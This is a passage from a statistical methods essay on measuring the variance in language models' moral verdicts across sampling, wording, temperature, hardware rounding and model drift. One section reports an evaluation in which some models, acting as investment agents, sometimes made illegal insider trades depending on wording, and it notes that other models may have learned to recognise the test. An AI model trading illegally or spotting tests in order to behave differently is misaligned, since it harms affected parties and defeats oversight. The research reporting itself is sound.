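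This works well only when the data are balanced. Smith and colleagues require the same number of answers in every cell, with none missing. Hung dropped the three models with unusable replies for this reason. One was Claude, which was among the more interesting cases because its developer publishes welfare assessments of its models.

A *mixed model* handles gaps in the data better. This kind of regression estimates each fixed effect individually, but estimates only a variance for the random effects. Researchers usually fit it by restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which finds the variances that would make the observed data most probable, after allowing for the fixed effects. Messing fits such a model with test items and prompt variants as random effects, and temperature and the choice of model as fixed effects, on the grounds that researchers pick models deliberately and treat temperature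 as a dose. The method does, however, assume a shape for the distribution of the random effects, normally a bell curve.

Neither method can make up for a small number of wordings. Shavelson and Webb call the estimation of variance components the "Achilles heel" of the theory and give a formula for the error. One squares each mean square in the estimate, divides by its degrees of freedom, adds the results together, doubles the sum and divides by the square of the estimate's divisor. For the example that gives

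2/100² × (3.33²/3 + 0.209²/392) = 0.00074

The square root is 0.027, so the estimate of 0.031 has a standard error almost as large as itself. Nearly all of that comes from the first term, with its three degrees of freedom. More draws per cell would hardly help, but more wordings would. (The formula assumes bell-shaped effects, so the 0.027 is rough.)

Simulations that report only averages can hide how imprecise a single estimate is. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* simulated 200 studies, each with 210 items scored under three phrasings of the instructions. In the case with a large phrasing effect, the average estimate was 0.365, close to the true variance of 0.362. But by Shavelson and Webb's formula, the standard error of a single estimate is about as large as the component itself, because three phrasings leave only two degrees of freedom.

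### Probabilities and log-odds

The example used probabilities, but many mixed models for yes/no data use *log-odds*, or logits. The logit of a rate *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). It is 0 when *p* is 0.50 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. The same step in logits therefore changes the probability by different amounts depending on the starting rate. Adding one logit raises a rate of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises a rate of 0.95 only to 0.98.

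The choice of scale affects how large the components are and whether some of them exist. In the table for Dana's dilemma, order shifted the rate by exactly 0.20 under every wording. In logits, the shift is 1.35 for the first wording, where the rate falls from 0.90 to 0.70, and 0.81 for the fourth, where it falls from 0.60 to 0.40. The interaction between wording and order is therefore zero on the probability scale but not on the logit scale, even though the answers are the same.

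Real data show the same dependence. The 2.7% share for prompt wording in Messing's knowledge-test analysis rises to 6.1% on the logit scale. Accuracy was around 85%, and the probability scale compresses differences near the top, which may explain some of the gap. Shares that include the draws are even harder to compare across scales, because on the logit scale the software fixes the draw variance at about 3.29 by convention instead of estimating it.

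Logit components are easier to understand when converted to probabilities. Sauter and Schirmer surveyed people as well as models and fitted a mixed logistic model to the human answers. The answers depended more on the scenario than on the person, with a standard deviation of 1.25 logits between scenarios and 0.55 between participants. A typical participant facing a typical scenario had a 61% chance of choosing the action that breaks a moral rule. Within one standard deviation of typical, that chance ranges from 31% to 84% across scenarios and from 47% to 73% across participants.

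The better scale depends on the claim. The probability scale is the natural one for measuring a stance, which is an average of verdict rates, or how often rewording changes the answer. The logit scale can mislead for these purposes. Averaging the eight cells of the example in logits and converting back gives 0.62, which isn't the model's stance. Logits are more suitable for a claim about what moves the model's preferences, since a model at 0.98 has little room left to move in probability, however strong the pressure. Anyone who claims that order "doesn't interact" with wording should name the scale.

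### One draw per wording

Many studies put each wording to a model only once. In the example's column where "permissible" comes first, the rates of 0.90, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.60 have a variance of 0.025, and the average variance of a draw within those cells is 0.185. A researcher with one draw per wording would see only ones and zeros, with a variance of about 0.21, and could not tell how much of that variance would have appeared from repeating a single wording. Attributing all of it to wording would overstate wording's effect more than eightfold.

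*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes how, in creative writing studies that sample only once, sampling variance gets mixed into the estimates of prompt and model effects. For the number of ideas that models produced, the prompt accounted for 4.2% of the variance, and repeated sampling from the same model accounted for 33.7%.

The most prominent recent case is *Brittlebench*, a benchmark study from Meta. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from well-known tests in ways that should leave the correct answer unchanged, adding typos, stray spaces, quotation marks and irrelevant context, and having a model paraphrase the questions. They then split the variance in correctness into variance between questions and variance between versions of the same question. The second part, their prompt share, was about half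 the total for most of the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) and more than a quarter for the two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

They ran each version once, so they call the prompt share an upper bound. Their full derivation has a third part, the variation between runs of an identical prompt. Dropping it is harmless only if identical prompts nearly always get the same result. Even temperature 0 doesn't guarantee this. Messing cites standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine percentage points between runs at that setting.

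Crossing the alterations with many questions lets us measure the average effect of typos, for example, because sampling noise mostly cancels out over thousands of questions. But with a single run, we can't tell whether typos affected one particular question or the model just happened to answer it differently that time. *Knowledge without Wisdom* has the same limitation and openly labels its last component as the interaction of all four facets combined with residual noise.

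Two further reasons count against applying the figure of one half to moral verdicts. First, a share depends on everything else in the total. Romanou and colleagues found prompt shares above half on the tests MMLU and GPQA and lower ones on four others. They attribute this to saturation, since many models have reached similar levels of competence on those two tests. A set of moral dilemmas that all divide a model about evenly would likewise give a large wording share, because the dilemmas differ so little. Second, paraphrasing was among the milder alterations. The worst paraphrase lowered average accuracy by no more than 1.2 points in every model except GPT-5, where accuracy fell by 5.7, while the worst typos and spacing changes lowered it by between 6 and 10 points.

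Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the draw variance, but it doesn't show how much the underlying rates vary between wordings. In the other column of the example, the rates of "permissible" verdicts are 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.40. A model that always gave its more likely verdict would answer "permissible" to the first two wordings and "not permissible" to the last two. The variance between wordings would then be 0.25, ten times the variance of the underlying rates. That figure is correct for the model at temperature 0, but it is a poor measure of how strongly the wording affects the model's preferences.

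### The generalizability and dependability coefficients

Generalizability theory has two numbers for how well a measurement works. Both compare the variance among the things a study sets out to distinguish, its *objects of measurement*, with the error in measuring them. In educational testing, the objects are students. In a study of one model's moral verdicts, they are usually the dilemmas, and in a study comparing models, they are the models.

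The *generalizability coefficient* is for relative claims, such as that a model judges lying more harshly than breaking a promise:

generalizability coefficient = object variance / (object variance + relative error variance)

Relative error consists of the interactions that involve the object, each divided by the number of conditions the study averages over. A wording that makes the model ten points more lenient on every dilemma doesn't add to relative error, because it doesn't change the dilemmas' ranking.

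The *dependability coefficient* is for absolute claims, such as that the model calls Dana's choice permissible 60% of the time. It has the same form as the generalizability coefficient but uses absolute error instead of relative error. Absolute error includes the general effects of the facets as well as the interactions, so a wording that makes the model more lenient about everything counts as error. The dependability coefficient therefore can't be higher than the generalizability coefficient.

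Brennan works through an example in which raters mark students' essays. The variance between students is 0.25. With three essay topics and two raters, the relative error is 0.09 and the absolute error 0.12. The generalizability coefficient is 0.25/0.34, or 0.74, and the dependability coefficient is 0.25/0.37, or 0.68.

Brennan then treats the three topics as fixed, which limits the claim to those topics. The student-by-topic interaction now counts as part of what the test measures instead of as error, so the coefficients rise to 0.88 and 0.86 even though the essays and marks have not changed. A moral study could raise its coefficient in the same way by treating its wordings as fixed, so readers need to know which facets were random before comparing coefficients.

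The coefficients also depend on the choice of dilemmas. Suppose the absolute error variance is 0.01, so a stance is typically off by 0.10. If the dilemmas range from clear wrongs to harmless acts and their stances have a variance of 0.09, the dependability coefficient is 0.90. If the dilemmas are all contested and their stances have a variance of 0.01, the coefficient falls to 0.50, even though each stance is just as precise. For Dana's dilemma alone there is no variance between dilemmas, so neither coefficient exists, and the standard error is the only sensible summary. Brennan advises reporting error variances alongside the coefficients in almost every case.

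### How little five models can settle

A coefficient is an estimate, and it can be a very poor one when there are few objects or conditions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* demonstrates this most clearly. It recorded 60,112 scored answers from six models on four safety benchmarks, with the models answering either directly or through one of three scaffolds. The generalizability analysis included only five of the models, because the mean-square method needs a complete table and one model had no usable data on one benchmark.

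The study calculated the interval around its coefficient of 0.251 by drawing five models from the original five, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the coefficient, 10,000 times over. The middle 95% of the results ran from 0 to 0.879, a range that includes both an average score that is worthless for ranking models and one that is very good for it.

The coefficient was so uncertain, despite sixty thousand answers, because the answers came from only five models. It depends on how much models differ in general, and five models give only four degrees of freedom for estimating that. There were also only four benchmarks, and the interaction between model and benchmark was the largest component, at 58.8% of the random variance. Such interactions can be strong in individual results. For example, the map-reduce scaffold splits a question up, passes the pieces to separate calls of the model and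 merges the replies. On a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8.

The estimate also changed under other reasonable analyses. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised the coefficient to 0.58, and using the data from before the study's exclusions lowered it to 0.00. A REML fit, which could keep all six models, gave 0.37. All three intervals started at zero, with upper limits between 0.75 and 0.89. The study concludes that its data can't support using a single composite safety score to decide whether to release a model, but also notes that they don't show such a score is worthless.

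## Sampling variance: the same prompt asked again

In the worked example on Dana's dilemma, draws accounted for 85% of the variance in single verdicts. This component is *test-retest variance*, the variance among answers when a researcher repeats a measurement without changing anything. For a language model, this means keeping the same model, text, option order and settings, such as temperature and the amount of reasoning allowed. The answers then all come from one cell, and if the model answers "permissible" at rate *p*, their variance is *p*(1 − *p*).

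The "same text" covers everything that reaches the model, including text the researcher didn't type. Huang intercepted the requests that AI companies' command-line programs send. By default, Anthropic's program added 17,766 characters of software-engineering instructions to each question and declared 30 tools. Even at its minimum settings, it added a few hundred characters, including a date stamp, so requests sent on different days were never identical. Huang avoided this in the main study by sending requests directly to the companies' APIs.

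A researcher can sample many responses to a prompt in one session, run it repeatedly at temperature 0, or run it again weeks later on a model with the same name. Only the first method measures sampling variance almost entirely on its own. Differences at temperature 0 come mostly from the hardware that runs the model, and differences over weeks may also come from changes the company made between runs.

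### What a few repeats can show

Suppose a researcher sends Dana's case three times and gets "permissible" each time. If the model's true rate of "not permissible" is *q*, the chance of this result is (1 − *q*)³, which falls to 5% when *q* is 0.63. So at the usual 95% level, the researcher can't rule out that the model answers "not permissible" 63% of the time, more often than it answers "permissible".

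The table gives the same limit for longer runs of identical answers. The last column shows how often a model that gives one verdict 90% of the time would produce such a run.

| Identical answers | Highest rate of the other verdict still compatible at 95% | Chance that a 90/10 model gives only matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 73% |
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 30 | 10% | 4% |
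| 59 | 5% | 0.2% |

Three runs are also a poor test of stability. A study that calls a verdict unstable whenever three runs disagree will mislabel a model that splits 90/10 between two verdicts as unstable 27% of the time. It will label an evenly split model stable 25% of the time.

A few repeats per dilemma are more useful when there are many dilemmas. With two options, the chance that two draws disagree is 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the chance that three draws are not all alike is 3*p*(1 − *p*). The share of dilemmas with a disagreement, divided by two for two draws or by three for three draws, therefore estimates the average draw variance. A thousand dilemmas with three draws each can give a good estimate of that average, although three draws provide little information about any one dilemma.

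### Repeating at temperature zero

At temperature 0, a model that gives one verdict 51% probability and the other 49% returns the first every time, so its answers don't show how close the two were. A researcher who computes a standard error from a hundred of these answers gets zero, which is correct only for the model at this setting.

When a model reasons before answering, the verdict at temperature 0 may be the less common one. Messing notes that always picking the likeliest token can lock in early choices that don't reflect the broader distribution of answers. Suppose a model starts its reasoning about Dana with the promise 40% of the time, the sister's illness 30% and the friend's other helpers 30%. If the first opening always leads to "not permissible" and the other two to "permissible", 60% of sampled answers are "permissible". At temperature 0 the model always opens with the promise,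 so it always answers "not permissible".

Some interfaces return token probabilities along with the answer. If the model answers without reasoning and its first token determines the verdict, one request is enough to get the verdict rate. Huang checked this on the open-weight model Nemotron-3-Nano and found that the rates in sampled answers closely matched the token probabilities.

Answers at temperature 0 can still differ between runs, because computers round the results of additions and the order of the additions affects the rounding. Many models run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which can only represent numbers just above 1 in steps of about 0.0078. For example, if 0.0016 and 0.0027 are added together first, they make 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If they are added to 1 one at a time, the total stays at 1, because each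 is less than half a step. The order of additions in a model depends on the type and number of processors and on how many requests they handle together, none of which a user of a hosted model controls.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature 0 under twelve combinations of these conditions. The standard deviation of nine percentage points that Messing cites comes from this study, for one reasoning model on a 30-problem mathematics contest where each answer is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about one point, even though over 90% of its answers diverged in wording. Accuracy understates how many final answers changed, because answers that change from wrong to right can offset those that change from right to wrong. With 32-bit numbers, only 2.2% of the answers diverged,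 but this format roughly doubles memory use and running time.

The divergences begin where two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the word "know" had a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have" in one run, but was a hundredth of a percentage point less likely than "have" in another. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured such shifts by running the same prompts 50 times alongside other requests. Token probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 changed noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed.

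A model computes a score for each token and then converts the scores to probabilities. With two options, a small rounding error *δ* in the difference between their scores changes the probability *p* of one option by about *p*(1 − *p*)*δ*, so the same error has about 25 times as much effect at *p* = 0.50 as at *p* = 0.99. Since *p*(1 − *p*) is also the variance of a single draw, rounding is most likely to flip a verdict at temperature 0 in the dilemmas with the most sampling noise.

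Yuan and colleagues tested only mathematics and programming, on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how often this happens with moral verdicts. Rounding can change the outcome at thousands of points in a long chain of reasoning, but at only one in a one-word verdict. In their data, the reasoning models were less stable than the others on the contest problems.

Yuan and colleagues also found differences between hardware set-ups at temperature 0.7, and they conclude that rounding adds variance on top of sampling. This matters for reproducing a run exactly from a fixed random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random picks, but it matters less for estimating a verdict rate. If rounding raises the probability on some draws and lowers it on others, each draw is still a yes/no outcome with some average rate, and the usual variance formula already includes the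 effect of rounding. A problem arises only when all the draws in a session share the same shift. For an evenly split model, a shared shift of 0.02 would be small compared with the standard error of 0.16 from ten draws, but twice the standard error of 0.01 from 2,500 draws.

### The same model name on another day

A model may behave differently weeks later even if its name hasn't changed. Huang documents a case of this in Claude Sonnet 4.6, comparing 768 matched trials from June and August 2026. Anthropic says it doesn't update the weights or configuration of an existing model identifier, but that the surrounding software, such as the safety classifiers and sampling logic, may change. It expects such changes to cause only "minor differences".

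Some behavior still changed considerably over those seven weeks. With reasoning switched off, one measure of the effect of option order shrank from −0.176 to −0.091, while the effect of replacing "approve" with "oppose" in the question stayed at −0.273. With reasoning set to low, the model wrote an average of 279 characters of reasoning in June and none in August. It also began to refuse two dilemmas about veterinary care.

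The drop in the order effect was measured on only 11 matched groups of prompts, so its size is uncertain, though two larger comparisons showed drops of 41% to 48%. Huang couldn't determine what had changed on Anthropic's side. Both measures track how sensitive the model is to the form of the question, so they don't show that its moral stances changed. But a researcher who tested one option order in June and the other in August would have mistaken part of this drift for an order effect.

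Huang also sent identical prompts to three other models on two occasions, and here the answers give little sign of drift:

| Model | Time between requests | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | two weeks | 98.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | four weeks | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | three to fourteen days | 85.6% |

Luna's answers disagreed in 14.4% of pairs, probably because of ordinary sampling rather than drift. Halving that rate gives an average draw variance of 0.072. A model that never changed would produce the same rate if it were split 92/8 on every prompt, or if it were evenly split on 29% of prompts and always gave the same answer on the rest. Luna's average stance moved by only 0.001 between the two occasions (95% interval −0.024 to 0.026), which also suggests ordinary sampling. To detect drift by comparing answers across occasions, a researcher needs to know how often two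 draws match within the same session.

Huang recommends recording the date of every answer and repeating some of the earlier prompts before merging data from different periods. Huang mostly finished one question form before starting the next, so for most models the effect of the date can't be separated from the effect of the form. Drawing one answer from every cell in each round would have spread any drift evenly across the cells.

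### How much of the variance is repetition

The broadest estimate of the share of variance due to repetition comes from creative writing. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* had twelve models list uses for a plastic bottle, answering each of ten prompts 100 times. Repetition accounted for 10.6% of the variance in how original the ideas were, compared with 36.4% for the prompt and 40.9% for the choice of model. As mentioned earlier, it accounted for 33.7% of the variance in the number of ideas.

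These shares don't apply to moral verdicts. An answer's originality score is an average over all its ideas, often dozens, which removes much of the randomness before the analysis begins, whereas a verdict is a single yes or no. The prompts also differed far more than paraphrases do, since one told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, and large prompt effects make the share for repetition smaller. However, according to the study, that share may include effects of server load and unannounced version changes, which would make it too large as a measure of sampling.

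In Huang's more relevant data, models rated the acceptability of actions on numerical scales, and repetition accounted for a median of 9.8% of the variance across question forms, ranging from 0.7% to 27.9% depending on the model and its reasoning setting. But ratings also behave differently from verdicts, because a model that alternates between 5 and 6 on a ten-point scale barely changes its rating, while the same variation could reverse its answer if it had to choose between "permissible" and "not permissible". Measuring repetition's share of the variance in verdicts therefore requires repeated verdicts, and that share will be highest on dilemmas where the model's answers are split.

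### Is a split verdict noise?

Some of this variation is part of the model's stance rather than error that hides it. When a model says "permissible" 95% of the time, a researcher can reasonably treat the occasional "not permissible" as error. But if the model is evenly split, its stance is 0.50, and more draws will only estimate that figure more precisely, not reveal a different answer. Going from 25 draws to 2,500 reduces the standard error from 0.10 to 0.01.

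Some researchers take several draws and report the majority verdict, which treats the split as noise. If a model answers "permissible" 70% of the time, the majority of five draws will be "permissible" 84% of the time, so the model looks more consistent than it is. If a model is evenly split, the majority verdict is random however many draws the researcher takes. Reporting how often the model gives each verdict avoids both problems.

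Apart from rounding, a model computes the same probabilities each time it gets the same prompt, and the sampling software adds the randomness. One could therefore treat the probabilities as the model's stance and the individual draws as noise. The probabilities are what a researcher wants to estimate, but the verdict rate also depends on temperature, a setting outside the model. If a single token decides the verdict, a model that splits 70/30 at temperature 1 splits about 84/16 at temperature 0.5 and 60/40 at temperature 2. A report of a model's stance therefore needs to state the temperature as well as the set of wordings. The most useful temperature is usually the one that the model's users get.

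For those users, the split is part of how the model behaves. If two people send Dana's case in the same words to an evenly split model, there is a 50% chance they get opposite verdicts. A researcher who samples the model a thousand times can accurately predict how often this will happen, but the sampling doesn't make it less likely.

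## Wording variance: the same dilemma in other words

Two people describing Dana's case to a model will rarely use the same words, so they may get opposite verdicts even from a model that always gives the same answer to the same text. *Wording variance* measures this effect. It is the variance in verdict rates across different wordings of one dilemma, minus sampling noise, as in the worked example.

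Estimates of wording variance differ widely. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) reworded parts of medical dilemmas and found that on average fewer than 9% of recommendations changed. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) rewrote whole scenarios and found that one model's rate of choosing an action changed by 99 percentage points. Both teams intended their rewordings to preserve everything morally relevant.

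### When the question itself changes

Rewordings range from one altered detail to a new set of instructions. In Dana's case they might look like this:

| Change | Example | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edit | The move is on Sunday instead of Saturday | Usually nothing |
| Paraphrase | "Dana had agreed to help" replaces "Dana promised to help" | Emphasis, or a fact that some readers find relevant |
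| Viewpoint | Dana tells the story as "I" | Who seems to be asking, and how far to trust the account |
| Question form | "Wasn't this wrong?" replaces "Was this permissible?" | What a "yes" means |
| Placement of instructions | The list of options moves to the system message, which a developer places ahead of the user's text | How the model handles the task |

The amount of changed text is a poor guide to whether the question has changed. In the first full wording of Dana's case, Dana promised to help and the sister asked for company. In the second, Dana had agreed to help, and the text mentions no request from the sister. A reader who thinks promises are more binding than ordinary agreements, or that a sick relative's request carries weight, has a reason to judge the two texts differently. Deleting a single sentence can also change the question. One of the surface edits by van Nuenen and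 Sachdeva removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a story about body image.

A useful test of whether two texts pose the same dilemma is whether someone could defend different verdicts by citing a difference between the texts. Nobody could do so by citing Sunday. Viewpoint is harder to classify, because a narrator's account is evidence about the narrator as well as the events. The form of the question can also change what the model has to judge, since someone may think Dana's choice was permissible and still not support it. Moving the instructions changes neither the story nor the question. A paraphrase can therefore change the dilemma even when a much larger rearrangement of the prompt would not.

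Human readers can help apply this test if the texts make sense to them. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticize a 2025 test from which Schröder and colleagues concluded that recent models' moral judgments are highly sensitive to wording. One altered scenario in that test, "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten", changes the meaning of the original and barely makes sense. Dillion and colleagues had people rate the clarity of such scenarios and found that models agreed better with people on the clear ones.

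Careful reviewers can also overlook unintended changes. Two reviewers for van Nuenen and Sachdeva checked 100 altered stories. One noted unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8, and only one story was on both lists.

### Surface edits and the noise floor

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva made three kinds of surface edit to their 2,939 stories. They changed an irrelevant detail, removed a sentence, or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather. Each kind of edit flipped between 6.9% and 8.1% of verdicts, or 7.5% overall. They conclude that this lies largely within the models' "noise floor" of 4% to 13%. That noise floor is generous, since it counts any disagreement among three runs, while a flip compares one new answer with the majority answer from those runs.

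The correction below is a new calculation from their published figures and does not appear in their paper. Suppose a model gives one of two verdicts with probability *p* and the other with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. Three runs fail to agree with probability 3*pq*. The majority of the three is the first verdict with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²*q*, and a fourth answer then differs from it with probability *q*. Adding the mirror case, where the majority is the second verdict, gives

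chance of a flip from asking again = *pq*(1 + 4*pq*)

Dividing this by 3*pq* gives (1 + 4*pq*)/3. That ratio is close to one third for a model that nearly always gives the same verdict and exactly two thirds for a model whose verdicts are evenly split. The expected flips from asking again are therefore between one third and two thirds of the published floor.

| Model | Three runs not unanimous | Flips expected from asking again | Flips after surface edits |
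|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% |

In three of the four models, surface edits flipped more verdicts than asking the same question again would. Only DeepSeek V3's rate lies inside the expected range. The calculation assumes two possible verdicts, but the study allowed five, and the ratio can exceed two thirds when three or more occur. This should matter little, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva excluded only 40 stories for receiving three different verdicts in three runs.

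The excess is small, between 2 and 5 verdicts per hundred across all four models, so surface edits still matter much less than the larger changes. But a model's repeatability poorly predicts how it will respond to these edits. DeepSeek V3's repeated answers disagreed more than three times as often as GPT-4.1's, yet the two models had almost the same flip rate after surface edits.

The flips also cluster in particular stories. With three edits and four models, each story had twelve verdicts that could flip. If 7.5% of verdicts flipped at random, about 39% of the stories would have no flips, but 59% had none. In a sample of 200 stories, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that edits and retellings flipped more verdicts on stories where a model's repeated answers to the original varied more. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3.

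### Viewpoint and instructions

The 24.3% flip rate for changes in point of view is hard to interpret because the original Reddit posts were already in the first person, so the study's "first-person" version kept the narrator's viewpoint. That version removed references to Reddit, asked whether the narrator was "at fault" instead of "the asshole", and changed the instructions and verdict labels to match. It flipped 21.3% of verdicts. The third-person version, which calls the narrator "the main person", flipped 27.3%.

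So most of the effect appeared without any change of viewpoint. It may come from the new labels and instructions, or from the new question, since a person can be at fault for a mishap without being an asshole. The six extra points for the third-person version better indicate what viewpoint adds, though that version also had its own labels. The changes in verdict were far from random. Verdicts that blamed only the narrator flipped about 9% of the time after surface edits and 42.3% of the time in these two versions, and verdicts tended to shift toward blaming both parties or neither.

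Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested 100 unedited stories, changing only how they asked for the verdict. Asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system message flipped 22.5%. Moving the instructions flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. With 100 stories per model, each of these two rates has a standard error of three to five points.

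These rates aren't directly comparable with the 7.5% for surface edits. The 100 stories come from the sample balanced by verdict, so GPT-4.1 had blamed the other party in only a quarter of them, compared with 55.6% of the full dataset. Those verdicts are the most stable. The 22.5% also doesn't isolate the effect of moving the instructions. The paper describes the moved instructions as identical, but the version in its appendix also shortens the definitions of the verdicts.

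Removing the instructions altogether had the largest effect, changing 55% of verdicts. The share that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Some of this change comes from the model that sorted the free-form advice into verdicts. On a validation sample, it matched the two human readers only 47.5% and 55.9% of the time, and it recorded "no verdict" for 40% of the replies, compared with 15% to 19% for the readers.

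Extended reasoning only slightly reduced the sensitivity to instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured set-ups on 69.2% of stories with extended reasoning and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did so on 61.3%, and V3 on 58.6%.

### Question forms and named terms

In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) kept the stories fixed and varied the wording of the question. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages, on up to 105 short stories. They asked the question plainly ("Was what Finn did wrong?"), in the negative ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"), as a choice between "wrong or right", and with "or not?" at the end. They also asked each question with the opposite term, such as "right" in place of "wrong".

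The form of the question made little difference when models answered in a free-form sentence and a judge model read the whole sentence. On a scale from 0 to 1, a story's score typically moved by 0.04 or 0.05 between the plain question and the other forms. When models had to open with "yes" or "no" and a fixed rule scored only that word, the negative question moved scores by 0.22.

Most of that larger shift came from the rule used to read the answers. "No" in reply to "Do you not agree with what Finn did?" can mean that the model agrees or that it doesn't. Huang and colleagues compared the opening word with the full sentence in the same replies. The two conflicted in 31.3% of replies to negative questions, compared with 3.3% for plain ones. Recording only the first word would have shown a large wording effect even though the model's stated judgment had hardly changed.

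Whether the question uses "right" or "wrong" has a more genuine effect. With plain yes/no questions, models leaned towards "no" in every combination of model and language. On average, the share of replies that called an act wrong was 22 percentage points lower when models were asked whether it was wrong than when they were asked whether it was right. People in Schuman and Presser's crime experiment had the opposite tendency, agreeing too readily with whichever statement they heard.

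The lean reversed when models chose between two full statements marked with letters, and they favored the statement containing the term named in the question. This preference averaged 0.08, where 0 means no effect, and ranged from 0.02 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-6.1 sol to 0.20 for Mistral Medium 3.5. It is separate from the preference for the second-listed option, so swapping the options doesn't cancel it, and the researcher also has to ask the question with each term.

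Huang and colleagues sent some prompts three times to separate the effects of wording from sampling. With free-sentence answers, the three judgments conflicted on 2.5% of prompts for plain questions and 4.0% for negative questions. Switching the named term moved the score by at least half the scale in 8% of comparisons with free sentences and 27% with lettered statements. Sampling is unlikely to explain most of the 8%, since the 2.5% includes any conflict among three answers.

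Changing the evaluative words also altered the pattern of judgments, almost as much as changing the model did. When Huang and colleagues switched from one pair of terms to another, such as from wrong/right to oppose/support, the same model's scores across stories had a median correlation of 0.82. Two different models asked with the same pair correlated at 0.72. Part of the wording effect may be legitimate, since opposing an act and calling it wrong are different judgments, but comparisons between models should use the same terms throughout.

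### Rewriting a scenario and rewording a phrase

Libert and colleagues tested nine models as agents that had to take or withhold one action. In one scenario, the model monitors an industrial site and must decide whether to stop a chemical leak before legal review ends. In another, it decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it decides whether to answer a customer's question about data policies directly, when its instructions favor linking to a web page. Each scenario had five full paraphrases at each of five levels of stakes, and Libert and colleagues sampled every cell 100 times at temperature 0.7.

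At each level, the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest rates of action among the five paraphrases. Each model's largest gap ranged from 46 points for Mistral Large to 99 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and exceeded 50 points for eight of the nine models. Sampling can't account for gaps this large. If all five paraphrases had the same true rate, 100 draws from each would typically produce a gap of no more than about 12 points.

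However, each of these figures is the worst of fifteen, from five levels in each of three scenarios. The paper's stability score is more representative because it corrects for sampling noise and covers all five levels. The score is 1 − s/0.55, where s is the typical standard deviation between paraphrases and 0.55 is the largest standard deviation that five paraphrases can have. Llama 3.3's score of 0.59 on the data-policy scenario means a standard deviation of about 22 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.76 on the upgrade scenario means about 13. The standard deviation for Dana's dilemma in the worked example was 18 points.

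Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, the least stable model, was stable in the data-policy scenario. Averaged over the paraphrases, it gave the customer a direct answer almost 100% of the time at every level. With an average that high, the rates for individual wordings can differ very little, so the model's 99-point gap must have come from one of the other two scenarios.

A separate experiment by Libert and colleagues compared types of rewording. They used a published scenario in which a model managing investments can trade illegally on inside information, and took 300 draws for each version. They measured the effects with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Four models made the illegal trade at least sometimes, and for these the average effects were:

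| What changed | Cramér's V |
|---|---|
| Name of the stock, the tools, the AI system or its manager | 0.11–0.16 |
| Name of the company, or formatting | 0.20–0.25 |
| Wording and sentence structure, alone or with other changes | above 0.53 |

The rate of illegal trading differed by 49 to 89 percentage points between the most and least favorable versions, depending on the model. Across six runs of an unchanged prompt, again with 300 draws each, the rate varied by only 3 to 10 points, about as much as expected from sampling alone. The other three models, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B, never made the trade under any wording. Libert and colleagues note that those models may be robust, or they may have learned to recognize this scenario.

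Chandak and colleagues made much smaller changes. Each of their 50 physician-reviewed dilemmas offers two defensible recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or not. For the wording test, they separated each case into a neutral frame and the phrases that express a value, such as a patient's stated wish. They wrote ten paraphrases of each phrase, at five levels that changed from 20% to 100% of its words, and put them into the case one at a time. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered each version ten times.

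When Chandak and colleagues repeated the original text, 3% of answers differed from the model's usual choice. This share averaged below 9% at every level of paraphrase and reached 23% when they reversed the meaning of the phrases. They conclude that the models respond to values rather than surface wording.

The reversals give some support to that conclusion, but they also show how few answers these paraphrases could have changed. If turning a phrase into its opposite changes fewer than a quarter of the answers, most of these decisions don't depend on that phrase, and rewording it is unlikely to change them either. An average can also hide a few sensitive cases. A rate of 8% could mean that every dilemma became slightly less stable, or that four of the fifty reversed completely. Chandak and colleagues found no significant difference between paraphrases and repeats, but their rank-based test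 can easily miss large changes confined to a few dilemmas.

### Why the studies disagree

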